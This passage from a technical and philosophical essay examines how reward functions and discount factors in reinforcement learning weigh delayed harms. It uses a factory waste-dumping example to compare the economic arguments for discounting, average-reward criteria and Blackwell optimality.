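An absolute prohibition conflicts with continuity. Suppose someone thinks that no gain can justify any risk of poisoning the river. Continuity requires that a larger gain exactly offset some small risk of poisoning, which she denies. A reward function must give the poisoning a finite penalty H, so an agent that gains 1 from an action accepts any risk below 1/H. If H is a million, this limit is one in a million. If the poisoning comes 1,000 steps later and γ is 0.99, the limit rises to 2.3%.

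One response is to drop the continuity axiom, as Hausner did in 1953, and use several utilities ranked by priority, as in a lexicographic objective. If the prohibition concerns a particular act, the designer can instead remove that act from the available actions. The agent then cannot dump the waste, whatever the value of γ, but it may still cause the same harm in another way.

Incomparable values conflict with completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable, and distinguish this from indifference. If a judge were indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it, but if she finds them incomparable, it may not. A reward function gives both sentences a number, so one is better or they are equal. Alice can leave some pairs of policies unranked when she describes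 her task, but the reward function that Abel and colleagues' algorithm returns will rank them anyway. An agent has to do something, and it can pick an option without anyone judging it better, but it is a mistake to read the resulting numbers as a moral verdict.

Fairness between persons conflicts with independence. Suppose the waste must go to one of two villages, where it will do a harm of 5. Many people would rather toss a coin than pick a village, even if they consider the two outcomes equally bad. Independence rules out this preference, because under independence any mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either. The rule of helping the worst-off favours the coin, since each village then has an expected harm of 2.5 instead of one village having 5. But under a weighted sum, the coin's value is the average of the other two values, so it can't be higher than both.

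Limits on expected harm can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained MDPs. Suppose the waste example has an undiscounted harm budget of 0.5. Dumping the waste for certain exceeds the budget, so treating it is better. But dumping with a probability of 5% and treating otherwise has an expected harm of 0.25, which is within the budget, and an expected gain of 0.05, so it is better than treating for certain. Mixing each option with a 95% chance of treatment has therefore reversed the preference.

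Promises and judgments about what someone deserves conflict with the Markov condition because they depend on the past. Suppose removing some old waste would cost the factory more than the benefit is worth. If the factory promised the village to remove the waste, it ought to do so, and otherwise it may leave it. The waste is the same either way, so if the state records nothing else, a Markov reward has to rank the two options the same way in both cases. Whether the factory deserves a fine likewise depends on what it did earlier. Keeping a promise requires memory but does not violate dynamic consistency, since the factory can prefer keeping it both when it makes the promise and when the time comes.

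### Putting history into the state

The standard reply is to enlarge the state. Adding a yes-or-no entry for whether a promise is outstanding lets the reward depend on the promise. In the two-room example, the state can record which button the agent pressed last. For the villages, it can record whether a fair draw took place, so that "harmed after a fair draw" and "harmed by choice" become different outcomes with different rewards. Preferring the coin then no longer violates independence.

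Pitis gives a general construction. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical situation and the agent ranks all future policies alike after both. The new states therefore record the past only as far as it affects the agent's preferences. With this method, a fixed γ of 0.9 can express even the preferences in the Cliff Example, if the state records how many steps the agent has spent on each of the upper paths and the rewards shrink accordingly. But the agent can stay on those paths as long as it likes, so the number of states is unlimited. Pitis notes that the construction can produce uncountably many states even when the original problem has few.

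Finite records can also require an unmanageable number of states. Each yes-or-no entry can double the number, so 20 possible promises can multiply it by about a million. If the factory can dump waste at any step and each load causes harm 1,000 steps later, the state has to record whether the factory dumped waste at each of the last 1,000 steps, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations. An agent that learns from experience would almost never meet the same combination twice, which is why Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

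The designer can also keep the record herself and pass on only the resulting rewards, since Bowling and colleagues allow her to observe more than the agent does. But the agent may then receive different rewards in situations it cannot tell apart, with no way to learn why.

A reward machine keeps the record small by using a limited number of internal states. It changes between them when specified events occur, and uses a different reward function for each change. For promises it needs only two states. Making a promise switches it to "outstanding", and keeping the promise switches it back. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines, average reward and logical formulas about time. Each of these three can express some task that the other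 two can't. The comparison found no method that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

Adding history to the state doesn't make every moral preference expressible as a reward. Someone who rejects all trade-offs that involve poisoning the river still rejects them when the state includes the whole past, and someone who can't compare justice with mercy still can't. If the designer lets any fact about the past count as part of the state, almost any pattern of choices can satisfy the Markov condition, so the reward hypothesis barely constrains what goals can be like.

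## Reasons for discounting and whether they apply to harm

The axioms in the previous section permit a constant γ below 1 but do not require one. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 in the waste example, and so counts a harm of 5 as 0.0002, needs a further reason. Economists and philosophers have argued about such reasons for over a century, mostly in the context of saving and investment, where the question is how much people should give up to make others better off later. The waste example is about harming people later, and some of the reasons apply to that much better than others.

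### Making endless sums finite

Without discounting, returns in an endless process can be infinite, so it seems that γ should be below 1. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, attributes to the economist Tjalling Koopmans the stronger claim that a discount rate of zero over an infinite future leaves no utility function to maximise.

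Endless streams can also be compared without discounting. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much a nation that goes on for ever should save. He assumed a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimised the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of it. If the shortfall is 8 in the first year and halves every year, the total shortfall is 16, even though total enjoyment is infinite. The method needs a policy that approaches Bliss quickly enough to keep the total shortfall finite. Ramsey argued that his model always has one, but not every endless process does.

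Even where discounting is the most convenient way to keep returns finite, the need for finite returns doesn't determine how much a later harm should count. Returns are finite at γ = 0.99 and also at γ = 0.999999, where the harm of 5 still counts as 4.995. The factory dumps its waste at γ = 0.99 but treats it at γ = 0.999999. Pitis writes that reinforcement learning has historically used a constant γ for practical reasons, and that nobody had established that it suits human preferences in general.

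### The chance that everything stops

One can also read γ as a probability of survival. Suppose the process has a chance 1 − γ of stopping after each step, and that nothing counts once it has stopped. The reward at step k then arrives only if the process has survived k chances to stop, which has probability γᵏ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is exactly the discounted return. At γ = 0.99 the process lasts 100 steps on average and reaches step 1,000 about once in 23,000 runs.

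On this reading, a later harm is just as bad as an early one, but it may never happen because nobody may be left to suffer it. Nicholas Stern relied on this argument in his review of the economics of climate change for the British government. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, his whole rate of 0.1% a year represents the background risk of human extinction. With one step per year, that gives a γ of 0.999, at which the factory treats its waste. Justifying a γ of 0.99 in the same way would require an extinction risk of 1% every year, which would leave humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century. Beard and Kaczmarek note that even a 0.1% risk, if it were today's, would make people more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

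The argument justifies discounting harm only if the harm would stop mattering when the process ends. People downstream can live on after a factory closes or a simulation ends. Suppose that at each step the factory has a 1% chance of closing and the town has a 0.1% chance of disappearing. The factory's later profits should then be discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, but the harm by 0.999. The harm therefore counts as 1.84, and the factory should treat its waste. A designer who uses 0.99 for everything assumes that the town vanishes along with the factory. She can avoid this by modelling closure as a state in which profits are 0 but the countdown to the leak continues, and by setting γ to reflect only the risk to the town.

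The agent must also have no influence on the risk. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, restrict this kind of discounting to background risk, and count in full the expected loss from any extinction risk that comes from our own choices. Suppose humanity has a wellbeing of 1 and a background extinction risk of 0.1% per year. Its expected future is then worth 1,000, and an action that adds a one-off extinction risk of 1% reduces that value by about 10. If the designer represents extinction only through a constant γ, the return leaves out this loss, because γ stays the same whatever the agent does.

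Finally, the risk must stay constant. If it were 0.1% a year for a century and then fell to zero, the weight of a later harm would never drop below 0.90.

### Uncertainty about the effects

Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that the time at which people live cannot change the value of their happiness, but he made an allowance for the greater uncertainty of our effects on later generations. One argument for building that allowance into γ is that distant effects should count for less because they are less certain than near ones.

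A harm in the distant future can be nearly certain. For example, a sealed container of waste may be almost certain to hold for ten years but almost certain to leak within a thousand. Uncertainty about the size of a harm also doesn't reduce its expected value. If the leak is equally likely to cause a harm of 0 or 10, the expected harm is 5, the same as if it were certain to cause a harm of 5.

Less certain effects should count for less, but an MDP already accounts for this through its transition probabilities. Suppose the waste has a 30% chance of leaking at step 1,000. The expected harm is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1, so the factory should treat the waste. If the designer also lowers γ to 0.9988 because the leak is uncertain, the weight at step 1,000 is about 0.3, so the agent multiplies the harm by 0.3 twice, counts it as 0.45, and dumps the waste. The lower γ also shrinks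 every other reward at that distance, including those that are certain.

Nuclear regulation can account for the probability of a future harm without discounting the harm itself. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, discusses requirements that a waste store have only a very small probability of rupture within ten thousand years. He points out that these requirements imply almost no discounting, since even a modest discount rate gives virtually no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

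Derek Parfit wanted to treat even the risk of extinction as part of the expected costs and benefits of each outcome. Beard and Kaczmarek think the disagreement is mostly about terminology. They prefer to keep extinction in the discount rate because the risk accumulates and extinction would remove everything that would have come later. That argument applies to risks that would wipe out the whole future, but not to doubts about whether one particular container will leak.

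### Later people may be richer

Economists usually discount goods and money for a reason that has nothing to do with impatience. If people in the future are richer, an extra unit of goods will matter less to them than it does to us. The Ramsey rule combines this with pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on goods, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of wellbeing only because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly extra goods lose their value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%. The rule is named after Ramsey, although Beard and Kaczmarek note that the formula does not appear in his paper.

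Suppose η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year. After a century people are about 7.4 times as rich, and a unit of goods is worth about a twentieth as much as today. The discount rate is therefore 3% a year even if δ is 0. Arrow tentatively puts δ at 1%, which makes r about 4%. With the slower growth rate of 1.2%, he gets an r of slightly under 3%.

The units of the reward determine which of these rates belongs in γ. Ramsey insisted on the same distinction between the rate for utility and the rate for sums of money. If a step lasts a year, γ = e^(−δ) when the reward measures wellbeing, and γ = e^(−r) when it measures money or goods. A designer who measures wellbeing but uses r counts growth twice. In the case above, a loss of 100 units of goods in a century is as bad as a loss of 5 units today. If she writes −5 into the reward function and then discounts by another 3% a year, the loss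 shrinks to 0.25.

Another reason to discount money is that it can be invested. About 0.25 invested at 3% grows to 5 in a century, so if the waste will cause 5 in repair costs, the factory could dump it and set aside 0.25 to pay for them. This justifies discounting harm only if somebody sets the money aside and keeps it for the victims, and if money can repair the damage. Money can replace a water filter but cannot bring back the dead. The result also depends heavily on the rate of return. Arrow reports that the United States government required public investments to return 10% in 1972 and 7% in 1992, based on corporate profits. Short-term treasury bills, which are almost free of risk, returned only 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A benefit of 1 fifty years away has a present value of 0.61 at 1% and less than 0.01 at 10%.

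The growth argument also applies only if the victims themselves are richer. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, observes that the standard model gives everyone alive at the same time the same consumption. But the people who would pay to prevent climate change live mainly in affluent countries now, while those who would benefit live mainly in poorer countries or are not yet born. If the town downstream has a fifth of the income of the factory's owners when the waste leaks, then with η = 1.5 a unit of goods matters about 11 times as much to the town as to the owners. If the victims are poorer than people today, g is negative for them and r can be negative too, in which case a later loss of goods would count for more than an earlier one.

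A high η also has consequences within the present generation. Beard and Kaczmarek describe an exchange in which the economist William Nordhaus favoured a relatively high η for climate policy. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that at η = 3, taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of that person's resources would be worthwhile even if over 99% of it was lost in the transfer. The arithmetic is right, since extra money is worth 5³ = 125 times as much to the poorer person, so less than 1% has to arrive. Anyone who uses such a value to play down losses to richer future people should also accept very large transfers to the poor today.

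Beard and Kaczmarek would put a concern for equality into δ, because η measures how much goods contribute to wellbeing, whereas equality concerns how much the wellbeing of better-off people should count. Parfit objects that some people in the future will be as badly off as anyone today, and that a discount based on the average gives their suffering less weight too. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these people's rich contemporaries will be better placed to help them than we are. This is a good answer when the question is who should relieve poverty, but it is much less convincing when the factory causes the poverty. A designer who wants to give priority to the badly off can make the reward depend on how well off the victim is, without changing γ.

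### The rates people choose

Stern's δ is 0.1%. Nordhaus used 1.5% in the 2007 version of his model of the climate and the economy, and chose his parameters so that the model would match observed returns on investment. In *Discounting Disentangled*, published in 2018, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. Their answers for δ had a mean of 1.1% and a median of 0.5%, and the most common answer was 0. The next table applies these rates to the waste example with steps of one year, and assumes that the rewards measure wellbeing:

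| Source of δ | δ per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | Treat |
| Median expert | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.007 | Dump |
| Arrow | 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | Dump |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.0000003 | Dump |

The factory treats its waste only if δ is below about 0.16%. Economists picked these rates for decisions about the next century or two. Stern's and Nordhaus's weights differ by a factor of four after 100 years, about 16 after 200 years, and more than a million after a thousand years.

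Surveys of the public give conflicting results. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick. When Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. When he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that asking for such a trade-off suggests to people that they ought to discount. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save the lives it promised a century later, in which case some of the 1.2% is uncertainty about effects rather than pure time preference.

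### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. The economist Roy Harrod, whom Arrow quotes, called it "a polite expression for rapacity".

Arrow gives the reasoning behind these verdicts. A moral judgment may treat people differently only because of some morally relevant property. Wealth can be such a property, but distance in time is not, so all generations should count equally. Lloyd quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who compares a person's location in time with race and gender as an equally arbitrary basis for treating people worse. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and Parfit similarly compare time with space, pointing out that nobody thinks a harm matters less for every mile between its victim and its cause.

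Small discount rates also have extreme consequences over long periods. At 1.5% a year, one death now counts for as much as 3.3 million deaths a thousand years from now.

Discounting does not benefit everyone alive today, because generations overlap. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) calculates that, at a pure discount rate of 3%, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as that of their children, if generations are 25 years apart. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. So a policymaker who lowers the discount rate for the sake of the unborn also takes a position on how to treat different age groups now.

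Ramsey's remark about imagination is a separate, weaker argument. Lloyd accepts that people picture their own distant future less vividly than their present, which may explain why they neglect it. But he doubts that anyone imagines 5,000 strangers today much more vividly than 6,000 strangers in seventy years. He also cites a survey in which people who were more impatient in their own affairs discounted less in public policy, which would be odd if weak imagination caused both personal impatience and policy discounting. Ramsey's own view is hard to pin down. A few years before the paper on saving, he told friends that he saw time in perspective, so the eventual death of everything had almost no present value.

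### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, approached the question from the other side. He did not ask whether impatience is right, but which conditions on a ranking of endless streams of consumption imply it. There are five:

- Continuity: if wellbeing changes only slightly in every period, the value of the stream changes only slightly.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a stream better or worse.
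- No complementarity: the ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Extremes: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Together these conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. This result depends largely on continuity. If every generation gets an extra 0.001 of wellbeing, the change is slight in every period, so continuity requires the change in total value to be slight too. But if all generations have the same weight, the gains add up to infinity.

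Arrow calls this result "a crushing answer" to those who want equal treatment. Koopmans was more hesitant, and Arrow quotes him as having an ethical preference for neutrality between generations. Koopmans's later paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* presents the result as a technical difficulty for someone with that preference, because no utility function for all consumption paths is both neutral about timing and consistent with the other postulates. Later work found further impossibility results of this kind, but one can resolve the conflict by giving up any of the conditions involved.

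In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006) reject a condition they call Independent Present, which is part of the ban on complementarity. It requires that the ranking of two streams that differ only in their first two periods not depend on what happens from the third period on. Without this condition, the value of a stream still depends only on the first period's wellbeing and the value of the rest, but the value need not be a discounted sum.

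Asheim and colleagues consider a case in which the present generation is better off than all later ones. They hold that the result cannot be worse if the present generation gives something up, all later generations gain equally, and the present generation is still the best off. Discounting can violate this principle. Suppose the present generation has a wellbeing of 10 and every later one has 1. If the present generation gives up 1, every later generation gains 0.005, for ever. At γ = 0.99 those gains are worth only 0.495 in total, so a discounted sum favours keeping the 1. They propose rules that count the present generation's wellbeing only when the future is better off. Whether a gain for the present matters then depends on how the distant future fares, which violates Independent Present.

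The waste example does not involve the conflict that Koopmans found. Dumping and treating differ in only two rewards, so one can compare them with equal weights, which gives −4 for dumping and 0 for treating. Accepting all five conditions would also not determine γ, because a discounted sum satisfies them at both 0.99 and 0.999999, provided that wellbeing has an upper and a lower limit.

### The demand for excessive sacrifice

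Arrow's argument for a positive δ starts from how much people now would have to sacrifice if all generations counted equally. In his example, only the first generation can make an investment, which pays a small return in every later period forever. With equal weights, however much that generation invests, short of its entire income, investing more would be better, because its loss is finite and infinitely many generations gain.

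Since such an investment is unrealistic, Arrow also considers a model in which every generation can invest. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With δ = 0, the best share of income to save is 1/η, a result he takes from Ramsey.
2. Estimates put η at 1.5 or less, so people should save at least two thirds of their income.
3. It is not morally acceptable to demand so much of any generation.
4. Therefore δ must be positive.

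The savings rate 1/η is derived for a very simple economy in which output is always proportional to capital. Ramsey also found that his calculations gave savings rates far higher than anyone would suggest, and he listed what the calculations left out. For instance, future inventions may make income easier to obtain, which is a reason to save less now.

A modest δ does not remove the demand for high savings either. In the same model, consumption and capital both grow at a rate of (α − δ)/η, where α is the return on capital, so the best savings share is (1 − δ/α)/η. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, Arrow's δ of 1% lowers the share from 67% to only 53%. Lowering it to 20% requires a δ of 3.5%, which gives a harm a century from now a weight of 0.03. An objection to δ = 0 based on its high savings share therefore surely applies to δ = 1% as well.

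A limit on what morality can demand of us also does not imply that later people's wellbeing is worth less. Arrow partly agrees. In the last part of his lecture, he suggests that each generation may give its own wellbeing extra weight but should treat all later generations alike. If w is the weight given to everyone later, the factory treats its waste when 5w > 1, or w > 0.2, whether the harm comes after ten years or a thousand. Arrow then argues that because each generation controls only its own choices, the outcome is roughly the path that a constant discount rate would produce. But this is a prediction about what a series of partly selfish generations would do, and it gives none of them a reason to think that a later harm is less bad.

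The argument also concerns saving, in which people today give up their own income to make others richer. A factory that treats its waste gives up a gain of 1 that it could get only by harming someone else. People can reasonably object to giving away two thirds of what they have, but that objection does not imply a right to poison those who come after them.

### Partiality towards those near in time

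Many people think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, even though the strangers' lives are worth just as much. Perhaps it is also acceptable for people alive now to care more about those who will live soon than about those who will live later. Greaves separates the question of how good an outcome is from the question of what someone ought to do. Partiality belongs to the second question, so it can support discounting without implying that later wellbeing is worth less. Beard and Kaczmarek defend their discount in this way, and call it absurd to think that present wellbeing is simply better.

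In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen appeals to partiality between generations to support a positive discount rate, while acknowledging that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero. The next generation are our children, and later generations are increasingly distant relatives. A single person has no such tie to most of the next generation, but Mogensen applies the idea to the world community as a whole, which is related to everyone's descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he concedes this view depends on distance in the family tree rather than in time. A factory owner cannot easily use the argument, because the factory isn't the world community and the town downstream may be full of strangers at any date.

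Lloyd goes further, claiming that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people, whether or not they are kin. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can deactivate only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought the person in the bunker should save the 5,000. A pure discount rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to produce that answer. Lloyd responds to Caney's charge of arbitrariness by arguing that nearness in time is a relation between two people, like friendship or shared nationality, and that many philosophers think such relations create special obligations.

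Critics can accept all this and still deny that it applies to the factory. The person in the bunker chooses whom to save from missiles she did not launch, whereas the factory would cause the harm itself. A father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's child to buy his own a present. Parfit made this distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he allowed that a government may give priority to its own citizens but denied that this priority extends to inflicting grave harms on foreigners. Lloyd also argues mainly about duties to help, and treats the extension to duties not to harm as a further question.

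In any case, his view would not support a constant γ below 1. He thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight of the future levels off above zero, but γⁿ falls towards zero as the delay n grows. If the weight levelled off at 0.3, the harm of 5 would count as at least 1.5 however late it came, so the factory would treat its waste.

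## Objectives that give every time equal weight

If a harm is equally bad whenever it happens, the obvious choice is γ = 1. This works in the waste example, where dumping is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and treating is worth 0. But in a process that never ends, the undiscounted total reward may not exist, so researchers have proposed other ways to rank policies without discounting. Some of these methods give a single delayed harm its full weight, and one gives it no weight.

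### When the undiscounted total exists

The undiscounted total is the limit of the partial sums r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N as N grows. It exists if the process has a known last step, or if an agent in a finite MDP is certain to reach a terminal state. It also exists if all rewards are 0 from some point on, as in the waste example.

Without discounting, the sum of rewards over infinitely many steps can be infinite, as with a constant reward of 1 or 2 per step. It can also have no limit, as with rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, whose partial sums alternate between 1 and 0.

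### Average reward and its blind spot

The average reward, or gain, of a policy is its long-run reward per step:

g = lim (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)] as T → ∞

The average-reward criterion ranks a policy that earns 2 per step above one that earns 1 per step, without a discount factor. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) recommends it for environments with no natural reason to discount.

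In the waste example, however, both actions have the same average reward. Once the harm has occurred, dumping has an average reward of −4/T over the first T steps, which goes to 0 as T grows. Treating also has an average of 0. Even a harm of a billion would not change this, because any finite amount divided by T goes to 0 as T grows. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note more generally that the average ignores any reward an agent gathers in finite time.

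Average reward does take repeated harms into account. Suppose a new load of waste arrives at every step, and dumping a load earns 1 immediately but causes a harm of 5 after 1,000 steps. If the factory always dumps, from step 1,000 on it earns 1 and causes a harm of 5 at every step, so its average is −4. Always treating the waste has an average of 0, so it is better however long the delay. An agent with γ = 0.99 would dump every load. Average reward therefore gives the right answer for a routine decision, but it is the same whether or not a single catastrophe occurs.

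The average reward also gives odd results for small risks of permanent harm. Suppose a policy has probability ε per step of starting a leak that causes a harm of 1 per step forever. If ε is above 0, the leak is certain to start eventually, so the average is −1 however small ε is. At ε = 0, the average jumps to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make it inefficient to learn by making small adjustments to the policy.

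### The bias

The bias of a policy measures what the average leaves out. It is the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the average:

b = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …]

If the partial sums keep oscillating, b is the limit of their running average. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines it this way. The policy chosen is the one with the highest bias among those with the highest average reward.

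| Action | Undiscounted total | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dump, with a harm of 5 at step 1,000 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Dump, with a harm of 1 per step from step 1,000 on | −∞ | −1 | 1,001 |

In the second row, the bias includes, at full weight, the harm that the average leaves out. The third row shows why the average has to be compared first. Its bias is high only because the first 1,000 steps are much better than the −1 per step that follows.

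Suppose the money saved by dumping lets the factory earn an extra 0.001 per step for ever. Dumping then has the higher average, so it ranks higher when the average comes first, however large the one-off harm is. It also has the higher undiscounted total, because the extra earnings add up to infinity. Anyone who thinks that a tiny permanent benefit cannot justify a disaster must reject both criteria or cap the value of the benefit.

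### Blackwell optimality

The average and the bias are also the first two terms of the discounted return as γ approaches 1. For a given policy and starting state,

V = g / (1 − γ) + b + terms that go to 0

The first term dominates when γ is close to 1. If two policies have the same average, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted return. In 1962, David Blackwell proposed using the whole expression. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every discount factor above some threshold below 1.

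Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise the proof:

1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one per state. Solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference in value between two policies is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is 0 everywhere, it is 0 at only finitely many values of γ.
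3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many states, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which any of these differences is 0.
4. Above that γ no difference changes sign, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way up to 1.

In the waste example, the threshold is the break-even value of about 0.9984, and treating the waste is the Blackwell optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that, in general, the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

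The proof works only if the MDP is finite. If the factory could choose any delay n for the harm, the threshold for each delay would be 5^(−1/n), which approaches 1 as n grows, so no threshold below 1 would work for every delay.

Blackwell optimality is not completely impartial between times. Suppose a harm of 5 is unavoidable, but the agent can choose whether it comes at step 1,000 or step 2,000. Both choices have the same average reward and bias, but the later harm gives a higher return at every γ between 0 and 1, so only postponing it is Blackwell optimal. Comparing policies only by average reward and bias treats the two choices as tied, which suits someone who wants strictly equal treatment of times.

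The same tie-break is useful when an agent should finish quickly. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1 and shrinks with each piece of text in the reasoning. They prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful reasoning. Discounting shortened two models' answers to a set of school mathematics problems by 22% and 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. But when they lowered γ too far for a third model, accuracy fell too, because brevity then counted for more than correctness.

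### How close to 1 is close enough?

A designer who knows the threshold can pick any γ above it and use ordinary methods for discounted problems. Without solving the problem first, she has to rely on a general bound. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest ones so far. Their bound applies to an MDP with n states, whole-number rewards of at most W in size, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if (1 − γ)/γ is below

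1 / (4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding the half down.

The waste example has about 1,000 states, W = 5 and M = 1. For these values, the bound guarantees the right decision only if γ is within about 10⁻³⁰² of 1, although any γ above 0.9984 would produce it. Their second technique works better in deterministic problems such as this one. Still, a bound that covers all problems of a given size must hold for the hardest of them, and the running time of many algorithms grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

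Allamigeon and colleagues also construct hard cases, one of which resembles a small risk of lasting damage. With seven states and M = 10, an agent can repeatedly take a reward of 1. Each time it does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that six unlikely moves in a row lead to a state with a reward of −1 per step forever. The Blackwell optimal policy never takes the reward of 1, because repeated attempts would make the disaster certain. A discounting agent refuses it only if γ is above about 0.999999. The general bound on 1 − γ for problems of this size is one in 280 million, which is 280 times stricter than this case requires.

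If only the average reward matters, a lower γ can be enough. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) derives a tight bound on the γ required. In the waste example, any γ is enough because dumping and treating have the same average reward, so an agent with γ = 0.99 is average-optimal even though it dumps.

An agent that has to learn the rewards from noisy data may also be unable to confirm which policy is best. Boone and Tuynman consider a choice between a policy that earns 2 per step in the long run and one that earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The second policy is better if θ is even slightly above 0, but if θ is exactly 0, the first is better because its immediate reward is higher. No finite amount of noisy data can prove that θ is exactly 0.

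Their algorithm handles this by treating averages as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance, which shrinks as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy goes to 0. But an algorithm can certify its answer after a finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both the average and the bias. For the factory, this would mean that data can never rule out that dumping has a tiny effect on long-run profits, and such an effect would override the harm of 5. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because Boone and Tuynman assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm.

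### Why γ drops out of a long-run average

Averaging each policy's discounted values over the states it visits in the long run removes the discount factor's effect on which policy ranks highest. Sutton and Barto derive this result in their textbook, and Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) discuss it in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*.

Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s. After one more step under the same policy, these shares are still the same. The average reward is g = Σ d(s) · r(s), where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in s. Let J be the average of the discounted values, Σ d(s) · V(s). Each V(s) equals r(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the next state also follows the shares d. So

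J = g + γJ, which gives J = g / (1 − γ)

Changing γ multiplies J by the same positive factor for every policy. Each reward has weight 1 in the return from the step where it occurs, γ in the return from the step before, γ² in the return from the step before that, and so on. Over a long run, these weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, whenever the reward occurs.

The result requires a policy that does not change over time. The long-run share of time the policy spends in each state must exist and not depend on the starting state. The discount factor must be below 1 and the same in every state. Each policy's values must also be weighted by that policy's own long-run shares, not by a fixed set of starting states. Naik and colleagues add that the discounting need not be exponential, as long as the weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum.

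γ can still affect what an agent does, because most learning algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value from the current state. In the version with a new load at every step, always dumping has J = −4/(1 − γ) and always treating has J = 0, so treating is better at every γ. But suppose the factory has been dumping for a long time and γ is 0.99. If it carries on, it gets −4 per step, which has a discounted value of −400. If it stops, it loses the gain of 1 per step but still suffers the harm from the last 1,000 loads, which has a discounted value of almost −500. So it carries on, and the same comparison comes up at every later step. Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect of γ with a choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps, where a low γ favours the first and a high γ the second.

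Long-run averaging does not help with a one-off harm either. The agent passes through each state of the countdown only once, so the long-run share of time it spends in them is 0, and J is 0 for both dumping and treating.

### Equal treatment against the Pareto principle

Economists have studied the same problem without MDPs, by asking how to rank infinite streams of wellbeing, with one number per generation. The Pareto principle holds that one stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off. Equal treatment means that the ranking does not depend on which generation gets which level of wellbeing.

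These two ideas can contradict each other. Let 0 stand for a generation harmed by waste and 1 for one that is not:

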